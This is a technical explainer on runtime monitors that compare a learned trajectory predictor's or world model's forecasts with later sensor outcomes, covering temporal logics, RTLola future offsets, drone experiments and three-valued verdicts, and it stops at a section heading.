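# Runtime monitors that check a learned component's forecasts against later outcomes

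## What does it mean to monitor a forecast?

A runtime monitor is a program that checks another system's behaviour against a written requirement while that system operates. Most runtime monitors check present conditions, such as a drone's altitude or its distance from the nearest aircraft. Many machines now also contain learned components that make forecasts. A self-driving car, for example, has a model that estimates where the car ahead will be in three seconds, and its planning software relies on that estimate to pick a path. A forecast monitor is a runtime monitor that checks such forecasts. In its simplest form, it stores each forecast, waits until the forecast time, and compares the forecast with what the sensors then report. The monitor uses this report, called the observed outcome, as the truth, although the sensors may be wrong.

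### Learned components that forecast

A trajectory predictor forecasts where road users or other moving objects will be over the next few seconds. It usually takes their recent tracks and a lane map as input. It outputs several candidate paths, each with a probability, because a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, and its past track often fits both. *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a current model that updates its forecasts as the scene evolves and takes 33 milliseconds on one graphics card to forecast for 16 road users. Motion planners use such paths as primary inputs, according to *Argoverse 2* (2023), a collection of recorded driving scenes. *Argoverse 2* also notes that driving recordings provide their own labels for forecasting, because they show what each road user did next. A monitor in a moving car can likewise check forecasts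 against what road users then do, and this may be the only way to notice a fault. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) warns that in unfamiliar conditions predictors often become much less accurate while their paths still look plausible and their stated uncertainty does not rise.

"World model" is a looser term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) is stricter and requires a model to predict what comes next from an action and the current state or observation; generating plausible video is not enough. *世界模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik,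 who proposed in 1943 that the brain keeps a small-scale model of reality for rehearsing events. It dates the deep-learning version to 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent can practise inside a simulation it has learned itself. Google DeepMind released its latest general world model, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026.

How easily a monitor can check a world model's forecasts depends on what the model predicts and how it handles actions. Some models predict pixels or sensor readings, which the monitor can compare directly with later observations. Others predict a compressed internal state that no sensor measures, so the monitor has to convert either the forecast or the observation before comparing them. *World Models* (2026), a survey, treats the ability to predict what would happen if the agent turned left instead of right as a defining property of these models. If the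 agent then turns right, the monitor has no outcome to compare with the forecast for the left turn.

### Runtime verification

The theory behind runtime monitors is called runtime verification. It is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that treats correctness as a mathematical property. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of observations from one run of a system. A *specification* is a requirement written in a language precise enough for a machine to evaluate. The monitor reads the trace step by step and outputs a *verdict* on whether it meets the specification. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) names two main activities in the field: creating monitors from specifications and evaluating traces against them. Engineers also have to instrument the system so that it produces a trace.

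Proving a system correct before it runs requires covering every run it could ever have. Model checking explores all the states of a mathematical model of the system, while theorem proving uses deduction. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, note that these methods face computational difficulties, especially when the system contains learned components. Runtime verification examines only the current run, but *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019) notes that it gives very precise information about that run. It also works on a black box, and Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, stresses that it applies even where nobody has a model of the system.

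Traffic forecasting comes close to that case. Proving that a predictor's forecasts will come true would require an accurate model of what human drivers will do, and if such a model existed, the car would use it instead of the predictor. Without one, the remaining option is to compare each forecast with what the drivers actually do at the time it covers.

A monitor has observed only the beginning of a run, so it needs a verdict for questions that can't be decided yet. For a forecast, the possible verdicts are *confirmed*, *refuted* and *inconclusive*.

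### Operators for time

Requirements about time need operators that ordinary logic lacks. Linear temporal logic (LTL) supplies them for traces made of discrete steps. In the usual notation, with φ and ψ for statements that are true or false at each step:

- "Always φ", or G φ, holds at a step if φ holds there and at every later step.
- "Eventually φ within D steps", or F≤D φ, holds at step k if φ holds at some step from k to k + D.
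- "φ until ψ", or φ U ψ, holds if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that.

The operators can be combined, as in a drone rule from *Two Ways to See the Future* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026). After every take-off, the drone must not take off again until it has reached flight altitude. The rule places "until" inside "always" because it applies to every take-off.

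The bound D guarantees a verdict after a finite number of steps. If a drone must reach its altitude within 100 steps, a monitor can tell whether it did after at most 100 steps. Without a bound, no finite trace can refute the requirement, because a drone that has not yet reached its altitude may still do so later. Forecasts with a fixed date are bounded in the same way as the 100-step requirement.

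Signal temporal logic (STL) applies these operators to measured quantities. *RTAMT* (2025), which presents a tool for building STL monitors, describes the logic as LTL plus real-time operators and numerical conditions on real-valued signals. For example, an engineer can write G[0,3] (gap ≥ 10) to require that the gap to the car ahead stay at least 10 metres for the next 3 seconds.

STL also gives each formula a number called its robustness margin. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the margin of "v is at most ε" as ε − v, the margin of "and" as the smaller of its two parts' margins, and the margin of "or" as the larger. "Always" over a stretch of time works like a chain of "and", so its margin is the smallest in that stretch. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) explains that a positive margin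 means the formula holds, and a larger one means it holds more strongly.

For a forecast, v is the *residual*, the difference between the forecast and the observed outcome. If the tolerance is 2 metres and the other car is 1.4 metres from its forecast position, the margin is 0.6 metres. At 2.5 metres, the margin is −0.5 metres and the forecast has failed.

### Checking states, warning ahead, checking forecasts

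Three tasks go by similar names and are easy to confuse.

Checking states or actions means checking what the system has done so far. In *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues build a monitor that computes a drone's distance to each nearby aircraft and raises an alarm if one is close and has been approaching for five seconds. Their language, RTLola, uses equations to turn streams of sensor values into streams of results. A monitor can also use a learned score. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) scores a robot's observations and actions so far by how much they differ from those of successful runs, and raises an alarm once the score passes a threshold. That alarm should come early, but it is based on the robot's behavior, and the monitor checks no forecast.

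Predictive monitoring uses a forecast to judge whether a system will stay safe, so that it can warn of a violation before it happens. In *Two Ways to See the Future*, Baumeister and colleagues fit a curve to a drone's last four altitude readings, extend it two seconds ahead, and warn if the extended curve breaks the altitude limit. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (2024) extrapolates the paths of a model racing car and a fighter aircraft in a similar way, and derives an upper limit on the prediction error from known bounds on the derivatives of the path. A poor extrapolation makes the warning unreliable, and the basic scheme does not check the forecast against what later happens.

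Monitoring a forecast means comparing it with what later happens. *A Fleet Learning Architecture for Enhanced Behavior Predictions during Challenging External Conditions* (Wirthmüller, Klimke and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple monitor built at Mercedes-Benz, called a prediction watchdog. It stores each predicted position in a buffer with a countdown. Because the position is relative to the moving test car, the program keeps subtracting the car's own movement from it during the countdown. When the countdown reaches zero, the program compares the stored position with the actual one. If the sideways error exceeds 0.2 metres, the watchdog logs the forecast and its inputs for retraining.

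The trial ran at 25 updates a second over more than an hour of motorway driving. The logged errors seemed to cluster where the car was braking or accelerating sideways. The trial covered only the test car's own motion, which the team found quicker to set up. That leaves out much of the difficulty, because a car can always measure its own position, but another road user may have disappeared behind a lorry by the time the forecast is due to be checked.

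The three tasks can give different results for the same events. In a hypothetical example, two cars drive at 15 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the rear car's predictor forecasts that the front car will hold its speed. The front driver instead brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. Three seconds later, the front car is 9 metres short of its forecast position and the gap has shrunk to 21 metres. A state monitor that requires a gap of at least 10 metres raises no alarm. A predictive monitor using the same forecast gave no warning, because the forecast showed a constant gap. Only the forecast monitor registers a failure. If the predictor instead correctly forecasts that the front car will stop, but the planner drives on regardless, the state monitor raises the alarm even though the forecast was right.

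### Issue time, due time and horizon

Unlike a reading of the present, a forecast has two times attached to it. The *issue time* is when the component makes the forecast, and the *due time* is the moment the forecast is about. The *horizon* is the interval between them. A *late verdict* comes at or after the due time and can be based on the observed outcome. An *early verdict* comes before the due time, so it must be based on something else, such as logic, physical limits or past residuals.

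Late verdicts are more reliable than early ones, but they arrive after the planner has acted on the forecast. A single late verdict is also weak evidence about the forecaster. A predictor that gives paths a probability of 70 per cent should be wrong about three in ten of them, and checking whether it meets that rate takes many outcomes.

### The running example

A car has a trajectory predictor that runs ten times a second. At each step k, it forecasts the position q(k) that one particular other car will have 3 seconds, or 30 steps, later. The forecast is confirmed, meaning it counts as correct, if q(k) is at most 2 metres from p(k + 30), the position that the sensors report for that car at step k + 30.

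The numbers come from *Argoverse* (2019), a benchmark of driving scenes from Miami and Pittsburgh. A predictor sees 2 seconds of movement and forecasts the next 3. The benchmark counts a miss when the end of the best forecast path is more than 2 metres from the true position. For its separate tracking task, *Argoverse* describes the same distance as half the length of an average American family car. A forecast that assumes the other car will continue at its mean velocity misses in 83 per cent of the scenes, which were selected for turns, lane changes, junctions and dense traffic. *Argoverse* also acknowledges that the recorded "true" tracks contain some error because the dataset is too large to check exhaustively.

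Benchmarks often let a predictor submit several paths and score only the one that came closest to what happened, which can be picked out only afterwards. On Argoverse 2, with a 6-second horizon, Prutsch and colleagues report an endpoint error of 1.20 metres for the best of six paths and 3.85 metres for the path their model ranked highest. A monitor needs one definite forecast to check, so the running example departs from the benchmark and uses the endpoint of the highest-ranked path.

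The timeline below numbers the forecasts F0, F1, F2 and so on. At each step, the monitor first checks the forecast that has come due against the observed outcome, then stores the new forecast.

| Time (s) | Forecast issued | Its due time (s) | Forecast now due | Forecasts still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | F0 | 3.0 | none | 1 |
| 0.1 | F1 | 3.1 | none | 2 |
| 2.9 | F29 | 5.9 | none | 30 |
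| 3.0 | F30 | 6.0 | F0 | 30 |
| 3.1 | F31 | 6.1 | F1 | 30 |
| 10.0 | F100 | 13.0 | F70 | 30 |

From 2.9 seconds onwards, 30 forecasts are always awaiting their outcome. This number is the horizon multiplied by the forecast rate, so a 5-second horizon would give 50. If the monitor checked all 30 points along each path instead of only the endpoint, 465 points would be awaiting their outcome at any moment: 30 from the newest forecast, 29 from the one before it, and so on down to 1.

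The monitor must also match each outcome to the right forecast. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 1.5 metres between two samples, so comparing a forecast with the outcome one step too early or too late can produce an error of three quarters of the tolerance, even if the forecast was exactly right.

A faster computer also cannot shorten the wait for a late verdict. If the predictor goes wrong at F0, the monitor cannot detect the error from the observed outcome until 3.0 seconds. By then the car, moving at 15 metres per second, has travelled 45 metres, and its planner has received 29 more forecasts from the same predictor.

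## How is a forecast paired with its outcome in a specification?

The prediction watchdog at Mercedes-Benz matched forecasts to outcomes with a hand-written buffer and a countdown. In stream runtime verification, an engineer instead writes one equation that compares a forecast with the position 30 steps away. A tool then builds the monitor, works out how many values it must store, and rejects equations that have no unique solution.

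### Streams, offsets and triggers

The method comes from hardware testing. *LOLA* (D'Angelo, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2005) described Lola, a language for monitoring circuits. Lola represents all data as *streams*, sequences with one value per time step. Input streams carry the observations, and each output stream has an equation that computes its values from other streams. A *trigger* is a true-or-false condition on streams that sends a notification whenever it becomes true.

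Time enters the equations through the *offset*. The expression s[k, c] means the value of stream s at a distance of k steps from the present one, where a negative k points to the past and a positive k to the future. The constant c is a default, which the monitor uses when the offset reaches beyond the start or end of the trace. For example, if the stream "miss" is true whenever a forecast fails, this equation counts the failures so far:

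```
misses = misses[-1, 0] + (if miss then 1 else 0)
```

Sánchez (2018), in *Online and Offline Stream Runtime Verification of Synchronous Systems*, describes the basic idea as separating time from data, with offsets handling the time and ordinary functions handling the values. A forecast monitor can therefore keep the same pairing and change only the comparison, which is a distance in metres for road users and a distance in a learned feature space for some world models.

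Stream-based programming languages such as Lustre forbid references to future values because a controller cannot act on a value that does not exist yet. A monitor only describes what should hold, so Lola allows these references, written as positive offsets, and delays the answer until the value arrives.

### Equations without a unique answer

Streams may refer to each other and to themselves, but some of these references make no sense. Lola detects those with a *dependency graph*, which has one node per stream and an arrow from each stream to every stream that its equation reads. Each arrow's weight is the offset used in that reference. The sum of the weights around a loop is the offset at which a value depends on its own stream.

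| Equation | Weight of the loop | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| s = not s | 0 | none |
| s = s and (t ≤ 10) | 0 | several |
| s = s[−1, 0] + t | −1 | one, available at once |
| s = g or s[1, false] | +1 | one, possibly only at the end of the trace |

A weight of zero means that a value depends on itself at the same step. In the second row, if t takes the values 0, 15, 7 and 18, then s may be false throughout, or it may be true at the first and third steps. The specification doesn't determine which answer a monitor should give, so Lola rejects every specification with a zero-weight loop. The rule also covers routes that pass through several loops, so a stream cannot depend on both its own previous value and its own next value, because going once round each loop gives a total weight of zero.

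The rule is stricter than necessary. For example, it rejects "s = s and not s", although this equation has exactly one solution, in which s is always false. However, Sánchez notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a specification over rich data types has a unique solution, whereas checking a graph for loops is easy.

Loops with a positive weight are legal, but they can make a monitor keep many steps open at once. The example in the last row of the table checks whether g will ever become true, and until it does, the monitor has to keep every earlier step open. D'Angelo and colleagues show that a rewrite sometimes avoids this. To check that a grant follows every request, a monitor can keep one stream that records whether a request is outstanding, and look only at its previous value. They used this method to remove all three positive loops from a specification for the PCI bus,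 a standard connection between computer components.

Forecasts with a fixed horizon need no loop, so the monitor waits a limited number of steps before it can check them. The *delay* of a stream, written Δ, is the largest total offset along any path of arrows that starts at it, or zero if no path has a positive total. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the monitor computes the stream's value for step j no later than step j + Δ. A verdict that reads a position 30 steps ahead has a delay of 30.

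### Streams without a common clock

In Lola, every stream receives a value at every step, which suits a circuit better than a car whose camera, radar and predictor run at different rates. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2017) therefore extends Lola to RTLola, where events arrive at irregular times and carry real timestamps. RTLola also supports sliding windows, such as the average of a sensor reading over the past two seconds.

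RTLola currently has two kinds of stream. An event-based stream computes a value when particular inputs arrive, and a periodic stream computes one at a fixed rate. A periodic stream can read an event-based one through a *hold* access, which returns the latest value, however old it is. Baumeister and colleagues explain in their RTLola tutorial that periodic streams let a monitor detect a frozen sensor, because the monitor keeps running even if no data arrive.

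The trade-off for this flexibility was that RTLola gave no access to future values, a limit noted in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). *Striver* (2018), by Gorostiaga and Sánchez, presents a related language for events at arbitrary times that has the same limit. Every loop in a Striver specification must pass through the strict past, so the monitor can compute each output immediately. *Two Ways to See the Future* (August 2026) added future values to RTLola.

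### The running example in two forms

In a specification, the forecasts q and the observed positions p become streams with ten values a second. Let "dist" stand for the straight-line distance. The first form compares an old forecast with the present position:

```
output error_back @10Hz := dist(q.offset(by: -30).defaults(to: p), p)
trigger error_back > 2.0 "forecast from 3 s ago refuted"
```

The second form compares the present forecast with a future position:

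```
output error_ahead @10Hz := dist(q, p.offset(by: 30).defaults(to: q))
trigger error_ahead > 2.0 "forecast made at this time refuted"
```

Both forms compute the same residuals but assign them to different times. The residual at step 30 in the first form is the residual at step 0 in the second.

| | Old forecast, present position | Present forecast, future position |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison at step k | q(k − 30) with p(k) | q(k) with p(k + 30) |
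| Verdict on F0 becomes available | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Timestamp of that verdict | 3.0 s, the due time | 0.0 s, the issue time |
| Stored forecasts | 31 | 31 |
| Steps that use the default | the first 30 | the last 30 |

The timestamp matters when an engineer diagnoses a failure. Suppose glare blinds the camera from 0.0 to 0.4 seconds and the predictor issues bad forecasts during that time. The first form reports failures from 3.0 to 3.4 seconds, when the camera is working again. An engineer who looks up the sensor data for those timestamps will find nothing wrong and may blame the predictor. The second form reports the failures from 0.0 to 0.4 seconds, when the faulty images were recorded.

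With a fixed horizon, this advantage is mostly a convenience, because the engineer can instead subtract three seconds from each timestamp, or delay a stream of issue times by 30 steps and print it with the alarm. Such fixes are harder for the take-off rule from *Two Ways to See the Future*. The time between take-offs varies, so subtracting a constant from the detection time would not identify the flight at fault. Baumeister and colleagues designed the future offset so that the alarm carries the timestamp of the take-off that caused it.

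At step 30, the monitor needs 31 stored forecasts: q(0), whose outcome has just arrived; q(1) to q(29), whose outcomes have not yet arrived; and q(30), which the predictor has just issued. The timeline in the previous section showed 30 because it listed the forecasts still open after the check, which no longer included q(0).

Baumeister and colleagues give a general formula. For a stream s, the monitor must keep

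max{ Δ(s), max(Δ(s′) − k) } + 1

values, where s′ stands for each stream that reads s, and k for the offset with which it does so. In the first form, the error stream has a delay of 0 and reads q with an offset of −30, which gives 0 + 30 + 1 = 31. In the second form, the error stream has a delay of 30 and reads q with an offset of 0, which again gives 31. The older formula in the RTLola tutorial leaves out the present value and gives 30. For 16 road users, the monitor would store 16 × 31 = 496 forecasts, which is very little memory for a modern computer.

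The defaults in both forms above need care because they replace a missing value with the one on the other side of the comparison, which makes the residual zero and lets the forecast pass. In the first form, this affects the first three seconds, before any forecast has come due. In the second, it affects the last 30 forecasts before the trace ends, which never receive an outcome. These verdicts should be inconclusive, but the specification marks them as passes without warning. One remedy is to add a stream that is always true, shift it by the same 30 steps with "false" as its default, and accept a verdict only where the shifted stream is true.

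### An operator that predicts and an operator that waits

*Two Ways to See the Future* adds two operators to RTLola. The first, predict, makes forecasts inside the specification, as in the altitude warning described earlier. It extrapolates from a model fitted to the last n values of a stream, or returns a default if fewer than n values exist.

The choice of model can change the verdict. Suppose a drone must stay below 10 metres, and its altitude in four successive seconds is 4, 6, 7.5 and 8.5 metres. Because the climb slows by half a metre each second, a second-degree polynomial fits these readings exactly. It gives 9 metres two seconds later, so the monitor raises no alarm. The best-fitting straight line rises by 1.5 metres a second and gives 11.75 metres, so the monitor warns of a violation. The predict operator accepts either model, and Baumeister and colleagues note that it could also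 use a machine-learning model. But a trajectory predictor usually also needs a lane map, and predict passes on only the recent values of one stream, so in the running example the forecasts come from outside as an input.

The second operator is the future offset used in the running example. The monitor takes the stream's value at the requested position, counting from the present onwards. If the trace ends before that position, it uses the default.

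The count skips times at which the stream has no value, so it can pair a forecast with the wrong outcome. If a tracker reports the other car's position only while the car is visible, and a lorry hides the car for one second, the thirtieth position after the forecast comes four seconds later instead of three. To avoid such errors, RTLola lets an engineer write an offset in seconds, but only for a periodic stream and only if the offset is a whole number of periods. At 10 Hz, the tool converts an offset of three seconds to 30 steps but rejects an offset of 0.25 seconds, because the stream has no value at that moment.

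Future offsets also create a new kind of circular definition in streams without a common clock. Baumeister and colleagues illustrate it with two streams. Stream a has a value whenever inputs x and y arrive together, and it reads the value of b two positions ahead. Stream b has a value whenever y arrives, and it holds the latest value of a. The loop has a weight of +2, so it passes Lola's test. But if x then stops arriving while y continues, a gets no new value, so the value of b two positions ahead is still the old value of a. That value of a therefore depends on itself through b.

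The monitor cannot predict when x will stop producing values, so the new version of RTLola forbids any loop that contains both a positive offset and a hold access or sliding window. It still forbids zero-weight loops and loops that combine an offset with a condition on whether a stream has a value. If a loop contains only periodic streams, the tool applies a less strict test. It converts the streams to a common period and checks the result for zero-weight loops.

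Even a specification without loops can need unlimited memory. This happens when a value in a periodic stream depends on an irregular future event, because there is no limit on how many periods may pass before the event arrives. In the running example, sampling the car's position at 10 Hz and then applying the future offset to the sampled stream avoids this problem, while the reverse order makes the delay infinite.

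### How the monitor keeps track of open forecasts

The monitoring algorithm in *Two Ways to See the Future* sorts its work into three sets:

- **R**, for resolved, holds values that the monitor knows.
- **U**, for unresolved, holds entries that will certainly get a value but are still waiting for data.
- **M**, for maybe, holds entries that may or may not get a value.

At step 0 of the running example, the forecast q(0) and the position p(0) enter R. The residual for step 0 starts in M, like every new output. The monitor confirms that the stream produces a value at this step and moves the entry to U. It cannot compute the residual yet because p(30) does not exist, so the entry stays in U. The same happens to the next 29 residuals. At step 30, p(30) arrives, and the monitor computes the residual for step 0 and moves it to R with its original timestamp.

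In this example, entries leave M at once. They stay longer if the existence of a verdict itself depends on the future. An engineer might want a verdict only if the other car is visible at the due time:

```
output checked
  eval @10Hz when visible.offset(by: 30, or: false)
  with dist(q, p.offset(by: 30).defaults(to: q))
```

Now the entry for step 0 stays in M until step 30. If the car is visible then, the monitor computes the residual. Otherwise it deletes the entry, and the forecast correctly gets no verdict. Lola did not need a third set because every Lola stream has a value at every step.

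Baumeister and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete for any specification with a unique solution. Soundness means that every value in R equals the value the equations define for that stream and time, and completeness means that every value the equations define eventually appears in R. For a forecast monitor, the theorem rules out bookkeeping mistakes, such as a lost forecast or a residual that changes after the monitor reports it. It does not cover errors in the input streams, such as a sensor's incorrect measurement of the other car's position.

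### The drone experiment

Baumeister and colleagues tested the predict operator on ten drone flights from the AirSim simulator. The monitor forecast whether the drone would leave its geofence (the permitted area) or exceed an altitude limit. It sampled the flights four times a second, fitted a straight line to the last five samples, and extended the line by up to three seconds. The specification scored the forecasts using the first of the two forms above, delaying each forecast by its horizon and comparing it with the present state.

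At a horizon of 0.25 seconds, the monitor predicted 94.7 per cent of the samples in which the drone was outside the geofence, and wrongly predicted a violation for 0.7 per cent of the samples in which it was inside. For altitude, the rates were 88 and 1.4 per cent. This horizon is one sample ahead, since there are four samples a second. Accuracy fell at longer horizons, especially for altitude. The text gives the tested horizons as 0.5 to 3.0 seconds, but the figure's axis starts at 0.25 seconds, and the quoted rates are for that shortest horizon.

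A much simpler method might do equally well at forecasting 0.25 seconds ahead. If the drone stays outside the geofence for five seconds, or 20 samples, a forecast that nothing will change misses only the first sample and scores 95 per cent. The evaluation doesn't include this comparison. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that the operator detects violations more than one second ahead with high accuracy, but they give figures in the text only for 0.25 seconds.

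The defaults also affect the scores. At the three-second horizon, the first 12 samples of each flight have no forecast to compare with, and the next four have only a default, because their forecasts were made before the fifth sample. The specification treats all 16 as forecasts that the drone will stay within its limits. Since a drone begins its flight near the starting point, most of these probably count as correct, which makes the false positive rate look slightly lower.

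The predictor in this experiment was a straight line, and the test checked only whether a limit would be crossed. A forecast could be wrong by several metres and still count as correct if it fell on the right side of the limit. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a monitor would assess a learned trajectory predictor. However, a few lines of RTLola were enough to pair forecasts with outcomes and score them.

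A second test measured how waiting for future values affects running time and memory use. The team wrote the requirement that a drone outside the geofence must be back inside two seconds later, once with a future offset and once with a past offset, and then varied the offset. The past form took about the same time at every offset, while the future form became slower as more entries waited for data. At the largest offset, it took 13.5 per cent longer. Memory use was nearly identical.

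The monitor in this test ran once a second, and the plotted offsets reach about 14 seconds, so it had about 14 entries open at a time. The running example has 30 open entries, so its overhead could be larger. But the measured runtimes were below 1.5 milliseconds, so an engineer is unlikely to choose between the forms based on the extra runtime. Baumeister and colleagues plan to translate future offsets into past ones automatically and correct the timestamps afterwards, which would remove most of the difference.

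### When the outcome itself is uncertain

When a residual is close to the tolerance, sensor noise may determine the verdict. In *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) extend Lola to handle this problem. Their language, RLola, splits each sensor's error into a constant part, such as a calibration error, and a part that varies from one reading to the next. It represents both parts with slack variables, which are symbols for unknown values between −1 and 1.

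Slack variables matter because errors can cancel. Suppose, in one dimension, that every position reading is wrong by the same unknown amount of up to 0.5 metres, and that the forecast is a straight line through earlier readings. The forecast and the observed outcome then contain the same error, which cancels in the residual. Ordinary interval arithmetic treats the two errors as unrelated and adds them, so a residual of 1.4 metres becomes a range from 0.4 to 2.4 metres. The verdict is inconclusive because the range extends past the 2-metre tolerance. With slack variables, the residual remains 1.4 metres and the forecast is confirmed. The errors may not cancel for a learned predictor that also reads a lane map, because its forecasts need not shift by the same amount as the position readings.

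Later readings can also change how earlier ones should be interpreted. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot whose position readings look acceptable at each step. The first reading is acceptable only if the calibration error is positive, and the fifth contradicts this. An analysis of the complete recording finds the contradiction, but the live monitor misses it because it checks each step separately to keep its memory use constant. RLola has only past offsets, so it supports the first form of the running example but not the second.

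### Which car was the forecast about?

So far, p and q have described one car. In traffic, road users come and go, and the monitor has to compare each forecast with the later position of the same road user. RTLola does this with parameterised streams, which are templates that the monitor copies for each new object. In the tutorial by Baumeister and colleagues, every aircraft near a drone has an identification number. When a new number appears, the monitor creates a set of streams for that aircraft, updates them only with its data, and closes them once no position has arrived for ten seconds. A forecast monitor would use p(id) and q(id) and pair them within each copy.

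Logics designed for perception systems let formulas refer to individual objects. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which the monitoring tool PerceMon supports, has quantifiers over the objects in a video frame and variables that store the time of a frame. A formula can therefore select an object in one frame and specify what must be true of the object with the same ID in a later frame.

All of these methods depend on the tracker that assigns each car its number. If the tracker loses a car after 1.5 seconds and later gives it a new number, the monitor never pairs the forecast with its outcome. A hold access makes this worse because the monitor keeps using the car's last known position. At 15 metres per second, that position is 22.5 metres out of date by the time the forecast is due, and the monitor will probably refute a correct forecast. If the tracker swaps the numbers of two neighbouring cars,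 the monitor compares the forecast with the wrong car, and the mistake cannot be detected from the residual.

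## What does logic settle before the outcome arrives?

With a future offset, the monitor computes nothing until the outcome arrives. Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues describe another strategy in *General Anticipatory Runtime Verification*, in which the monitor gives the most precise answer the observations allow at every step. For a yes-or-no question, the answer is "true", "false" or "both still possible". Such a monitor can sometimes confirm or refute a forecast well before the due time, but it usually needs some knowledge of how the situation can change in the meantime.

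### Every continuation must agree

The standard rule for definite verdicts comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. Let u be the part of the trace observed so far, w any infinite continuation of it, and φ an LTL formula. The verdict on φ is

- true if uw satisfies φ for every w,
- false if uw satisfies φ for no w,
- inconclusive in all other cases.

Suppose a predictor forecasts that a car will pass the junction without braking first, which in LTL is "(not brake) U passed". The forecast is true if the car passes without having braked, whatever happens afterwards, and false if it brakes first. Until the car does either, the verdict is inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues use an example of the same form, in which a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising.

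A program cannot try infinitely many continuations, so before the system runs, the method builds two automata, one for the runs that satisfy φ and one for the runs that violate it. It marks the states in each from which an accepted run is still possible. During the run, the monitor moves through both automata with each observation. Once the automaton for violations can no longer reach an accepted run, no continuation can violate φ, and the verdict is true. The verdict is false once the automaton for satisfying runs can no longer reach one. In the worst case, the finished monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but in the team's tests the number of states was in the same range as that length.

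Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, express the rule as two demands. *Impartiality* forbids a definite verdict while some continuation would lead to a different one. *Anticipation* requires a definite verdict as soon as all continuations agree. A monitor that meets both gives its verdict as soon as the observations so far determine it, and never has to withdraw it. No logic with only two truth values can be impartial, because every open question must be marked true or false. The default values in the previous section had this problem, since they passed forecasts whose outcomes had not arrived.

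Anticipation also means that a monitor cannot always work out a formula's verdict from the verdicts on its parts. Before the junction, "the car will turn left" and "the car will not turn left" are both inconclusive, but the combined claim that one or the other will come true is already certain. A monitor that judged the two parts separately would leave the combined claim open. That claim holds whatever the car does, so a verdict of "true" on it is no sign that the predictor has any skill.

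### Requirements that never get a verdict

Bauer and colleagues call an observed trace *good* for a formula if every continuation satisfies the formula, and *bad* if none does. A trace is *ugly* if no further observations could make it good or bad. A formula is *monitorable* if it has no ugly traces.

No monitor can settle the requirement that whenever the predictor forecasts a lane change, the car eventually changes lane. In LTL, this is G(r → F a), where r is the forecast and a is the lane change. A finite trace cannot refute it, because it sets no deadline, and cannot confirm it, because the predictor may later forecast a lane change that never comes. Every finite trace is therefore "ugly", meaning that no further observation can produce a verdict, so the monitor can stop at once.

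Engineers often write requirements that no finite trace can confirm or refute. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a published collection of specifications, and 43 of the monitors had a single state that always returned "inconclusive". Adding a deadline can make a requirement refutable. If the car must change lane within 50 steps of each forecast, one missed deadline refutes the requirement, although no finite trace can confirm it for all future forecasts.

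*The good, the bad, and the ugly* proposes splitting "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The monitor chooses between them by evaluating the formula as if the trace ended now. For the lane-change requirement, the verdict is "presumably false" while a forecast lane change has not yet happened and "presumably true" otherwise.

This refinement does little for a forecast with a fixed due time. LTL on finite traces has two versions of the operator "next", a strong one that is false if no next step exists and a weak one that is true. Until its due time, a forecast is presumably false if written with the strong version and presumably true if written with the weak one. Because the verdict depends only on which operator the engineer chose, a planner should treat both verdicts as inconclusive.

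### Why a bounded horizon guarantees a verdict

Let X stand for "next" and let d mean that the other car is within 2 metres of its forecast position q(0). The running example's first forecast is then X³⁰ d, meaning that d holds 30 steps from now. Before step 30, the car may still end up inside or outside the tolerance, so the verdict is inconclusive. At step 30, the observation determines whether d holds, and later observations cannot change that, so the verdict must be true or false.

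The argument works for any formula that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. In *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues calculate this number from the formula by counting nested "next" operators and subtracting any "previous" operators around them. The result is an upper limit on the wait, much like the delay Δ in Lola.

Logic alone cannot settle a forecast about a single moment early, since every position remains possible until the due time. A forecast that covers several moments can sometimes be settled early. If a predictor forecasts that the gap will stay at least 10 metres for the next 3 seconds, a gap of 9 metres at 1.2 seconds refutes it immediately. If it forecasts a lane change within 3 seconds, a lane change after 1 second confirms it. If the specification requires every point of a forecast path to be within the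 tolerance, the forecast fails at the first point where the car is too far away.

The monitor also needs to evaluate each forecast separately. A single formula such as "every forecast is correct" becomes false at the first failure and stays false, so the monitor gives no information about later forecasts. Kallwies and colleagues call this *initial* monitoring, because the verdict always concerns the start of the trace. In *recurrent* monitoring, each position in the trace gets its own verdict, so the monitor can register a failure at 0.4 seconds and still judge the forecast made at 0.5 seconds.

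The guarantee depends on observing the outcome. Bollig describes a verdict as what an observer can know, so two runs that give the monitor the same observations must receive the same verdict. If a lorry hides the other car at the due time, a run in which the forecast came true may give the same observations as one in which it failed. The verdict then stays inconclusive after the due time, possibly forever.

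### Assumptions that bring the verdict forward

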